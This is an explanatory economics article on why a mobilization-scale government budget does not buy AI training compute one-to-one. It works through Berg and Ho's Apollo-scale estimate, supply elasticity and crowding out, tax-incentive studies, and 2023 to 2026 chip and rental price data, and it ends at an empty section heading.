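# Why a mobilization-scale state budget does not convert one-to-one into AI training compute

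## How is a government budget turned into an amount of training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that computers carry out while they train an AI model. Researchers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. Developers have raised the figure steeply from one generation of models to the next, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 3, two years later, about 4 × 10²⁶, according to the estimates that Berg and Ho (2025) use in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

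Private companies have so far paid for almost all AI training compute, but the idea of a state project has gained ground. In the United States it is mostly called a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a project its top recommendation. The idea also appears in takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI capability grows once AI itself speeds up research and the economy. A modeller may suppose that a government devotes several percent of GDP to AI, and then has to convert that percentage into FLOP.

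The quick way is to multiply the budget by a fixed amount of compute per dollar, so that twice the money buys twice the compute. This works well for a buyer too small to affect market prices. It becomes doubtful at mobilization scale, where a state spends enough to change prices across the whole market for AI hardware. Seeing where it goes wrong requires understanding the steps in the conversion.

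### The links between money and FLOP

A budget set as a share of GDP first has to be converted to dollars. One percent of US GDP is a little over $300 billion a year. Part of the money buys chips and the servers that hold them, and the rest pays for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. All of this is AI capital spending, or capex.

The computing power that the hardware money buys depends on price-performance, measured in FLOP per second per dollar of hardware. This is a measure of speed, so the total compute in FLOP also depends on how long the chips run.

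Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, does this in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion compares specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ.

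A year's budget also buys a flow, the new chips delivered that year, whereas a training run uses a stock, the chips installed at the time. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. That implies roughly 13 million H100e were delivered in 2025.

The project still has to decide what share of its chips to use for one training run, and for how many days. It also has to allow for utilisation, the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach during the run, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

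### Apollo's share of GDP, converted

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated how much training compute a US national project could buy. They based its budget on two past projects. The Manhattan Project at its peak cost 0.4 percent of US GDP, which they put at about $122 billion a year today. NASA received about 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo programme, or $244 billion. They then calculated how many chips three years of spending at the Apollo level would buy, and how much compute a 100-day run on all of them would provide. The steps below expand the one-line calculation in their footnote, with intermediate results worked out from their factors.

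| Step | Factor | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US GDP | 0.8% | $244 billion a year |
| Part spent on hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, with price-performance rising 30% a year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 | hardware worth $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Price-performance, 16-bit arithmetic | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s |
| Switch to 8-bit arithmetic | 2 | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP/s |
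| Length of run | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 3.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The third row turns a flow of spending into a stock of chips. The project keeps everything it buys over three years, and each later dollar buys more because chips improve. The fifth row reflects that an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who had to train in 16-bit arithmetic would get half the total.

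The speed in the fifth row corresponds to about 17 million H100e, since one H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI compute operating in the world at the end of 2025 came to 12 to 16 million H100e. The training run would use nearly 6,000 times as much compute as training GPT-4 did.

Berg and Ho checked this result with a second estimate based on the sales of Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. They multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute, depreciated the hardware evenly over four years, and got about $99 billion of training hardware already in the country. They then extended the revenue trend, held the US share constant, assumed hardware was 80 percent of the cost of ownership, and got an average of about $230 billion a year for the years ahead. Old and new hardware together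 came to 27 million H100e, which they said would give "around 3e29" FLOP in 100 days.

The last figure, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, looks too high. At the 40 percent utilisation used in the first calculation, 27 million H100e give a little under 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take about 65 percent. The lower figure also matches the post's headline, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. The second route gives more chips than the first partly because it counts existing hardware, and presumably also because rising revenue puts more of the money into later years, when chips are better. The second route leaves out Google's own chips, which Berg and Ho say made up around a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

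The two routes give similar results, which Berg and Ho take as support for the estimate. However, the first is a purchase by the state, while the second is a forecast of what private companies would buy anyway, assuming the state then combines it all into one project. The similarity means that in mid-2025 an Apollo-sized budget was about as large as the whole expected US market for Nvidia's AI chips. A government that spent $244 billion a year would have had to replace the private buyers or bid against them for the same chips.

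### How generous the factors are

Several factors in the table tend to produce a high answer, even for a small buyer. The first is the 80 percent for hardware. Epoch AI's price-performance figure works out at about $45,000 per H100. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, allows only about $25,000 for the bare chip in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Epoch's price therefore presumably includes servers and networking, so the 80 percent should be compared with what companies spend on chips, servers and networking together.

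That share is usually below 80 percent. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts a typical AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68 percent, goes to IT hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of cloud companies' spending, records that Alphabet told investors about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) that about 75 percent of Microsoft's capital spending in the same quarter went to short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50 percent a year earlier. At 65 percent, Berg and Ho's figure of 1.2 × 10²⁹ falls to just under 10²⁹. Running costs make little difference, since a one-gigawatt site needs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate,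 according to *The finances of AI* (Epoch AI).

Timing causes a larger loss. A 100-day run that ends on 31 December has to start in late September, and chips need time between sale and first use. Epoch AI allows one to two quarters for this, which is why it counts only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 as operating. The lag may be shrinking. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported about three months from delivery to paid use in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If the three budgets fall in the calendar years 2025 to 2027 and the project spends each evenly, a one-quarter lag means that everything bought in the second half of 2027 misses the run. Those purchases make up about a fifth of the total computing power, because the last year's money buys the best chips. With a two-quarter lag, the loss is nearly a third.

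Large private purchases are already staggered this way. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's chips for the AI developer Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

The assumption that every chip works on one training run is harder to defend. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), found that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its users. In 2024 most of the research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still so in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the company's compute. A state project without customers wouldn't need compute for serving, but it would still need experiments. Berg and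 Ho themselves mention the trial runs that developers need before risking a very large one.

If 65 percent of the money goes to hardware, chips take three months to install, and the final training run uses half of the installed chips, Berg and Ho's figure drops from 1.2 × 10²⁹ to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a third of the original, but still about 1,800 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Corrections like these lower the answer by the same fraction whatever the size of the budget, so doubling the money would still double the FLOP. This proportionality matters most for a takeoff model, and it fails only if some of the factors change as the budget grows. Berg and Ho say they left such changes out. They list "substantial price effects from increased compute demand" among the difficulties they did not address, along with the geopolitical problems a war over Taiwan would cause. They did consider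 electricity, and concluded that it would not limit the project before chips did.

### What the market already spends

Whether a budget is large enough to move prices depends on the size of the market it enters, and that market has changed a great deal since Berg and Ho wrote. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that worldwide AI capital spending would approach an annualised $1 trillion during 2026, which is almost 1 percent of world output and about 3 percent of US GDP. In 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast about $500 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion by 2027, and he expected readers to find that forecast outrageous.

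The 3 percent figure compares a worldwide total with US GDP alone, so it overstates spending inside the United States. Goldman Sachs (2026) also put the worldwide total at about $1 trillion, with just under $600 billion in the US. *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (Open Magazine, 2026) gives the bank's US figure as $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP, rising to 2.5 percent in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure that covers investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking. That investment was 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. These figures can all be right because they count different things.

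Company accounts from the autumn give higher figures still. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts the latest quarterly purchases of property and equipment by five companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) at $230.4 billion in total, compared with $105.8 billion a year before. Four such quarters would come to about $920 billion. Some of that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. But the usual tallies omit SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Finance.ua in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

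Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend a trillion dollars between them in 2027. But in a November Bank of America survey of fund managers, cited by PYMNTS, 52 percent expected at least one of the big data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months.

Apollo's 0.8 percent of GDP, now about $260 billion a year, would be a fairly minor addition to worldwide AI capital spending, equal to about a quarter of the annual total. Five companies spend nearly as much in three months, and one company plans to spend more than $260 billion in 2027. If worldwide spending kept growing at the 70 percent a year that Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud firms, it would rise by the same amount in about five months without any state budget.

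A government that wanted to change the course of AI development by spending would therefore have to go well beyond Apollo. Three percent of US GDP would roughly double the present world market, and five percent would add about $1.6 trillion a year to it. At that size, some factors Berg and Ho could treat as constants may start to depend on the budget. The state's own orders could raise the price of chips. Factories could fail to deliver the chips in the year the money arrives, and finished chips could sit idle for lack of buildings and electricity. Some of the compute the state obtained might otherwise have gone to private developers.

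## What happens to price and quantity when spending rises faster than supply?

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent. If a 10 percent higher price leads sellers to produce 5 percent more chips, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists call supply inelastic when the elasticity is below one. The elasticity is enough to estimate roughly how a rise in spending divides between more compute and higher prices.

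### How a rise in spending divides

Let Q be the computing power that suppliers sell in a year, P its price per unit, and e the supply elasticity. The simplest supply curve has the same elasticity at every price:

Q = A·P^e

Here A stands for everything besides price that affects output, such as the number of factories and the quality of the chip designs. Total spending E is price times quantity:

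E = P·Q = A·P^(1+e)

Solving this for P, and then putting the answer back into the supply curve, gives

P = (E/A)^(1/(1+e))

Q = A^(1/(1+e))·E^(e/(1+e))

As long as A stays the same, output grows as E^(e/(1+e)) and price as E^(1/(1+e)). The two exponents add up to one, since whatever part of the growth in spending does not buy more output must go into price. For a tenfold rise in spending the results are:

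| Supply elasticity (e) | Output rises | Price rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times | 8.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 3 | 5.6 times | 1.8 times |

Spending converts one-to-one into FLOP only if the elasticity of supply is infinite. Even at e = 3, which would make the industry very responsive, ten times the money buys less than six times the compute.

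In reality A rises from year to year, which can hide the price effect. Suppose e is 0.5, and better chips and new factories triple A while total spending doubles. The price of compute then falls by 24 percent, but it is still 59 percent higher than it would have been without the extra spending. So falling chip prices, including any since 2023, don't prove that a spending boom has had no effect on prices.

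### What the government gets and what the world gains

The formulas describe the whole market, but a government will mostly care about how much compute it gets. Suppose private buyers spend 100 a year on compute at a price of 1, which gets them 100 units. A government then spends another 100. Private buyers still spend 100 and everyone pays the same new price, so each side gets half the output.

| Supply elasticity | New price | Units the government gets | From new output | From other buyers |
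|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 53.3 | 6.5 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.59 | 63.0 | 26.0 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 70.7 | 41.4 | 29.3 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 84.1 | 68.2 | 15.9 |

At the old price the government's money would have bought 100 units. With an elasticity of 0.5 it gets 63, so the price rise is all it loses, and it may well find that bearable. The world's output has grown by only 26 units, however. The other 37 units are compute that private buyers would have had. (They keep the chips they installed in earlier years, so they lose part of a year's deliveries and not part of their stock.)

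The government's own purchase, 63, is the relevant figure if it wants to train a larger model than anyone else. The world total, 126, matters for estimating how fast AI as a whole will advance. A modeller who ignores the price increase will overestimate this total at 200. One who applies the higher price to the government's purchase but not to private purchases will still overestimate it, at 163.

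Economists have found a similar gap with other subsidies. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, Wilson studied US states' tax credits for research and development (R&D), using data from 1981 to 2004. In the long run, a 10 percent fall in the cost of doing R&D in one state raised R&D there by about 25 percent, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. A tax credit could therefore look successful to a state's legislature even though national R&D had hardly changed.

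### The supply curve facing one buyer

Wilson's result arises because a small buyer can get output that others would otherwise have bought, as well as new production. Supply therefore looks elastic to that buyer even when the industry as a whole can barely expand.

The size of this effect follows from the buyer's market share. The government can buy what suppliers produce minus what the other buyers take. Call its share of the market s, so that the others have 1 − s. When the price rises by 1 percent, output rises by e percent. The other buyers meanwhile cut their purchases by n percent, which frees an amount equal to (1 − s)n percent of the whole market. Both amounts become available to the government, and dividing them by its own share gives the elasticity of the supply curve that it faces:

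(e + (1 − s)n) / s

Buyers who keep their budgets fixed in money have n = 1, since chips that cost 1 percent more mean 1 percent fewer chips. With n = 1 and e = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Government's market share | Elasticity it faces | Extra compute from 1% more money | Cost of one more unit, relative to the market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.93% | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.40% | 2.5 |

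The last column is above 1 because each additional purchase raises the price of everything else the government is buying. When the government buys a tenth of the market, this effect adds 7 percent to the cost of another unit, which it can safely ignore. When it buys half the market, the effect adds 50 percent.

The world now spends roughly $1 trillion a year on AI capital. If other buyers kept spending that much, a government would need to spend about $110 billion a year to get a tenth of the market, $1 trillion to get half, and $9 trillion to get 90 percent. Since $9 trillion is more than a quarter of US GDP, no government is likely to reach a 90 percent share by outbidding today's private buyers. It might come close if private investment collapsed, or in the market for a single component that it needed more than other buyers did.

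A budget equal to Apollo's share of GDP, about $260 billion a year, would give the US government roughly a fifth of the market. Total spending would rise by 26 percent, which would raise the price by 17 percent if the supply elasticity were 0.5. The government would then get 14 percent less compute than at the old price, or 19 percent less if the elasticity were only 0.1. The price effects that Berg and Ho left out are modest for the budget they studied, about as large as the correction for spending 65 rather than 80 percent of the money on hardware. These effects would have been larger in mid-2025, when the market was smaller.

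Much depends on n, which nobody has measured for a government entering the AI market. Companies that think they are in a race might insist on the same number of chips at almost any price, which would put n near zero. A government with half the market would then face an elasticity of 1 instead of 2, and each extra chip would have to come from new production. If private buyers already doubted their returns, n could be well above 1, and a moderate price rise would lead many of them to stop buying.

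### Why the elasticity rises with time

The same industry can have a supply elasticity of 0.1 over a few months and 3 over several years. When demand jumps, producers have only their existing factories. They can run extra shifts, put off maintenance or switch lines over from other products, but after that a higher price adds almost no output. Over a few years, they can build new plants, order more machines and train more people.

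*Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (House, Mocanu and Shapiro, 2019) models several of these mechanisms for capital goods, the equipment and buildings that companies invest in. Producers in the model can use their plants more intensively, draw workers and capital from other industries, and build up capacity over time, while buyers can turn to imports. Supply growth is limited by equipment that cannot be expanded quickly, adjustment costs, and workers whose skills do not carry over from one industry to another.

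When a state project has a deadline, the money it spends early buys the least. In the example above, a government matches private spending of 100 a year. If the supply elasticity is 0.1 in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third, the government gets 53, 63 and 71 units, for a total of 187, compared with 300 at constant prices. Spending more slowly would buy more for the same money, but a government that has decided to mobilize presumably wants the compute soon.

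Suppliers also have to believe that the demand will last before they expand. A chip factory takes years to build and many more to pay for itself, so a company that expects the programme to end in three years may prefer to collect the higher price and not add capacity. In the model by House and colleagues, domestic capacity stays above trend after a temporary tax incentive expires, and producers then sell more abroad. Chipmakers may not have that outlet if the government that stops buying accounted for half of the world market.

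Sellers sometimes keep list prices steady during a shortage and let the lead time, the gap between an order and working equipment, grow instead. The formulas then overstate the price rise, but the government is no better off in the short run because it has to wait longer for its equipment.

### Who receives the extra money

The supply curve also determines how spending divides between production costs and rent, which is payment to sellers above the amount needed to bring the goods to market. The area under the curve is the cost of production. If the elasticity, e, is constant, this cost is e/(1+e) of total sales, and rent is the remaining 1/(1+e). Of every additional dollar of spending, sellers keep 91 cents as rent at an elasticity of 0.1, 67 cents at 0.5, 50 cents at 1 and 25 cents at 3.

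The extra income from higher prices goes to whoever owns the scarce input. In AI that could be the chip designer, the memory maker, the factory that joins processor and memory, the owner of a site with a grid connection, or engineers whose skills are hard to replace. This assumes that sellers compete. A dominant seller such as Nvidia may be able to raise its price when demand grows even if its suppliers still have spare capacity.

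A government can recover some of this money by taxing the profits of domestic suppliers, though it can't so easily tax those of a memory maker in South Korea. Suppliers may also use their profits to build more factories. But the rent buys no chips in the year the government spends it, which is what matters for a compute projection.

### Goolsbee's estimates

The best-known evidence that government support partly goes into higher prices in this way comes from *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee 1998), which studied tax breaks such as the investment tax credit. This credit lets a company subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. It increases demand for equipment without making it cheaper to produce. If supply were perfectly elastic, the pre-tax price would not change and buyers would get the whole credit.

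Goolsbee found that a 10 percent investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, so sellers captured between a third and two thirds of the benefit. He estimated the short-run supply elasticity at around 1, which is the third row of the tables above. The higher prices lasted several years, and wages in the capital-goods industries also rose. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports. Both conditions would hold in a mobilization for AI, because backlogs would be long and the market would already be worldwide, leaving no imports to relieve it.

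His other study from that year, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), applied the same idea to people. Most R&D spending goes to salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly. Goolsbee compared federal R&D spending with the earnings of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Federal spending raised their pay significantly, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), which gives the study period as 1968 to 1994, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such gains.

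Goolsbee concluded that, because of the higher pay, the usual estimates of how much research government money buys may be 30 to 50 percent too high. That would mean roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent effect is higher pay. Forbes ASAP made a much stronger claim, that most of the money went into salaries. Goolsbee also noted that when the government bids for electrical engineers, a computer maker without any federal contract has to pay its own engineers more and can then afford less research. This is the same transfer from other buyers as in the example above, with engineers in place of chips.

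### What later work found

Goolsbee's finding that tax incentives raise equipment prices has not held up well. Whelan (2000), in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices*, objected that tax incentives were correlated with changes in producers' costs. If Congress offers larger incentives in years when materials are expensive, equipment prices will rise for reasons unrelated to the tax break. Once he controlled for the cost of producers' inputs, Whelan found no relationship between incentives and prices, and his evidence favoured a flat supply curve. Goolsbee (2000), in *The Importance of Measurement Error in the Cost of Capital*, estimated that errors accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the tax measure such studies use. After correcting for them, he still found that taxes significantly affected prices and investment.

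House and colleagues used a longer record than Goolsbee, with quarterly data on 30 types of equipment and 20 types of structures from 1959 to 2009. They estimated how prices, purchases and domestic output moved with the tax subsidy for each type, accounting for oil prices and President Nixon's price controls of 1971 to 1974, both of which disturbed equipment prices. They could reproduce Goolsbee's finding using his original years and the data as published at the time, but it shrank both when they used revised data and when they added more years. In some of their specifications, prices still rose by about as much as the subsidy, but modest changes in method made the effect disappear.

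Quantities moved far more clearly than prices. A subsidy of one percentage point raised purchases of equipment by about 2 percent and domestic production by about 1 percent, with imports making up the difference. In House and colleagues' data, the typical volatility of purchases was 11 percent, against only 2 percent for prices. They also cite Edgerton's study of the mid-2000s boom in farming, mining and construction. Makers of tractors and excavators raised output a great deal, and Edgerton found little sign of higher prices.

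This is the best general evidence against the pessimistic rows of the tables, and a modeller who assumes an elasticity of 0.1 for several years should have a reason specific to chips. It does not settle the question for AI, however, because about half of the extra equipment in House and colleagues' estimates came from foreign factories, and a buyer that moves the world market has no other market to turn to. They also argue that supply can expand more easily because capital-goods production is a small part of the economy and can draw workers and materials from elsewhere without much strain. AI capital spending in the United States is already near 2 percent of GDP, and mobilization would add several more percentage points. Finally, their estimates come from subsidy changes that moved purchases by a few percent or a few tens of percent, so the same elasticity may not hold when spending doubles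 or grows tenfold.

The finding on pay has held up better, though later estimates are smaller. In *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, Wolff and Reinthaler (2008) found that subsidies in several rich countries raised business R&D spending by roughly 20 percent more than R&D employment, which they took as a sign that subsidies may raise pay. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 20 to 30 percent. If pay explains the whole gap, about a sixth to a quarter of the extra money went to higher pay. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004 as the government changed its tax relief on researchers' pay. When the relief covered a 10 percent larger fraction of the wage, wages rose by about 2 percent in the short run and 2.4 percent in the long run. If the cause were only a shortage of researchers,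 the effect should have faded as more people trained, but it did not. In their model, firms and workers share the gains, which would explain a lasting effect.

There is stronger evidence against the claim that government money crowds out private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing, so the paper uses predicted changes in defence R&D to isolate the effect of the funding. It finds that a 10 percent increase in government-funded R&D led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm. Some of the extra private money may have gone into higher pay, since the paper measures spending. But productivity also rose, which is hard to explain by pay alone.

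If private AI companies responded to the government's entry by spending more, assuming that their budgets stay fixed would overstate how much compute the government gets. Suppose the government spends 100 and private buyers raise their spending from 100 to 150. At a supply elasticity of 0.5, the price would rise to 1.84, and the government would get 54 units instead of the 63 it would get if private budgets stayed fixed. World output would reach 136 units instead of 126, so AI as a whole would have more compute.

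## How much of the spending growth since 2023 went into higher prices?

Buyers spent about five times as much on AI chips in 2025 as in 2023, so the private boom is a fair test of how much the supply of AI hardware can grow when spending rises. Until the end of 2025, almost none of the extra money went into higher prices for the same hardware. In 2026, higher prices, mainly for memory, accounted for perhaps a quarter of the growth in spending.

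### Chip purchases from 2023 to 2025

Spending on chips can grow because sellers charge more for the same chip, because buyers switch to a better, more expensive one, or because they buy more chips. Only a higher price for the same chip adds no compute.

Epoch AI's quarterly spending estimates add up to $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. About three quarters of that went to Nvidia's leading chips, which were the H100 and the closely related H200, followed from late 2024 by the Blackwell generation's GB200 and GB300. The table compares spending on these chips with the number sold.

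| Nvidia's leading chips | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (2025 dollars) | $28 billion | $85 billion | $148 billion |
| Chips sold | 0.9 million | 2.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Average price | $32,000 | $30,000 | $38,000 |
| Computing power sold (H100e) | 0.9 million | 3.2 million | 8.7 million |
| Price per H100e | $32,000 | $27,000 | $17,000 |

The chip counts for 2023 and 2024 come from Epoch AI's sales data. The 2025 counts are based on the totals in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which puts sales by the end of 2025 at 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s. Each of these chips counts here as 2.5 H100e. All the counts are estimates. For the last quarter of 2023, for example, Epoch AI gives 422,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90 percent range of 356,000 to 501,000.

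In 2024, spending and the number of chips both tripled. In 2025, spending rose by 74 percent, the number of chips by 36 percent and the average price by 28 percent. The average price rose because buyers were switching to far more powerful Blackwell chips, which cost around $40,000. The H100 itself got cheaper, falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 and then $26,000, according to Epoch AI. Computing power per chip doubled in 2025, so total computing power grew about 2.7 times.

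Epoch AI assigns each chip except the H100 one fixed price, so its data would not show a later rise in the price of a GB200. Comparing chip generations is more reliable. The price per H100e fell by almost half in two years, so a dollar bought about 37 percent more computing power each year. Epoch AI puts the historical rate at around 30 percent, and the gain should have been smaller than that if the boom had pushed prices far above their normal path.

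Epoch AI's own headline figure is higher, at 49 percent a year for all AI chips, because it uses each chip's speed in its best number format, and the GB300 is 50 percent faster than the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic. The gain was also uneven. It was only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when spending was growing fastest, and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over. The slow start may mean that Nvidia could charge a scarcity price for the H100, or only that there was no new generation to buy. Buyers may also have had to wait for chips, which no price series records.

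### Compute against capital spending

The more familiar comparison uses the capital spending of the big cloud companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together raised theirs by about 70 percent a year, to nearly $500 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. Epoch AI estimates that new installed compute worldwide grew 2.7 times that year. On those numbers, compute per dollar rose by almost 60 percent.

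However, the spending and compute figures cover different things. Epoch AI takes capital spending from company filings, which count all purchases of property and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses. If $100 billion of it had nothing to do with AI and did not grow, the AI part more than doubled in 2025, and compute per dollar rose by only about 30 percent. The five companies also own only 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Chip spending by all buyers is a better match for world compute, and it grew by 63 percent. Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026) reports a finding by the market research firm Dell'Oro that spending on data centres of every kind grew by 57 percent, to $726 billion. All of these measures grew far more slowly than compute.

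The gap between growth in computing power and growth in spending narrowed in 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The five cloud companies' quarterly capital spending was 2.18 times as high in the autumn as a year earlier. Dividing 2.5 by 2.18 gives a gain in compute per dollar of about 15 percent, a quarter of the gain in 2025.

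That comparison is crude, because companies pay for buildings before the chips arrive and because the 2.5 is an average since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown in compute growth, but they are not statistically significant. Any slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Some suppliers were still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips it shipped doubled.

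### Rental prices

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour, and rental prices respond to shortages faster than purchase prices do. Rental prices fell for a long time. An index from the data firm Silicon Data showed the hourly price of an H100 falling from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025 (Crosley, 2025, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*). Prices have since risen, by an amount that depends on the chip, the contract and the dates compared.

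| Data from | Chip and contract | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI chips in general | early 2026 to May | about +30% |
| SemiAnalysis | H100, one-year contract | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August 2026 | about +50% |
| Silicon Data | B200 | January to August 2026 | +10 to 20% |
| Ornn Data | H100 | January to October 2026 | +35% |
| Ornn Data | H200 | January to October 2026 | +160% |
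| Ornn Data | B200 | January to October 2026 | +120% |
| Nebius | H100, H200, B200, B300, on demand | 1 October 2026 | +17 to 21% |

The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips. The one-year contract price comes from *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers of compute. The Silicon Data figures come from World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. The Ornn figures, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, come from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54 percent for the H100 and 143 percent for the H200. Asianet Newsable describes the 143 percent as the gap above a straight-line depreciation path, so the Russian report may have confused two measures. The Nebius row, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS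 Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, is the cleanest comparison because one company repriced the same chips on one day, raising the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour.

The starting date explains some of the disagreement. In the Ornn data, B200 prices fell about 23 percent from January to early March 2026. They then rose from $2.31 to $4.95 by late April, according to Tunguz, a venture investor. That is a rise of 114 percent from the March low, but about 65 percent from January. Silicon Data already had the same chip at nearly $5 in January, so its increase looks small.

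The size of the price increase also depends on the type of contract. SemiAnalysis points out that most rental business runs on private contracts of six months or longer, while many indices rely on posted prices. Providers change their posted prices rarely and often late. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $3.92 for an on-demand H100 in November 2026, up from the $3.38 that Akash Network quotes from the same index for August. Reserved capacity cost $3.26. The largest AI developers sign for four or five years, and those who signed before the shortage still pay the old price. The average price paid must therefore have risen much less than the price of a new contract.

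Rents for AI chips can rise by a larger percentage than the price of new chips. Owners can't rent out more H100s than exist, so a jump in demand goes almost entirely into the rent. The card still sold for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). A government would therefore face smaller price increases if it ordered new chips than if it rented compute at short notice.

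An H100 rented for $3.06 an hour in September 2024 and was back to nearly $3 in August 2026, which is high for an ageing chip. If rents had fallen as fast as the price of computing power did between 2023 and 2025, it would have rented for about $1.50. Chip owners receive the difference.

### Memory and the suppliers' margins

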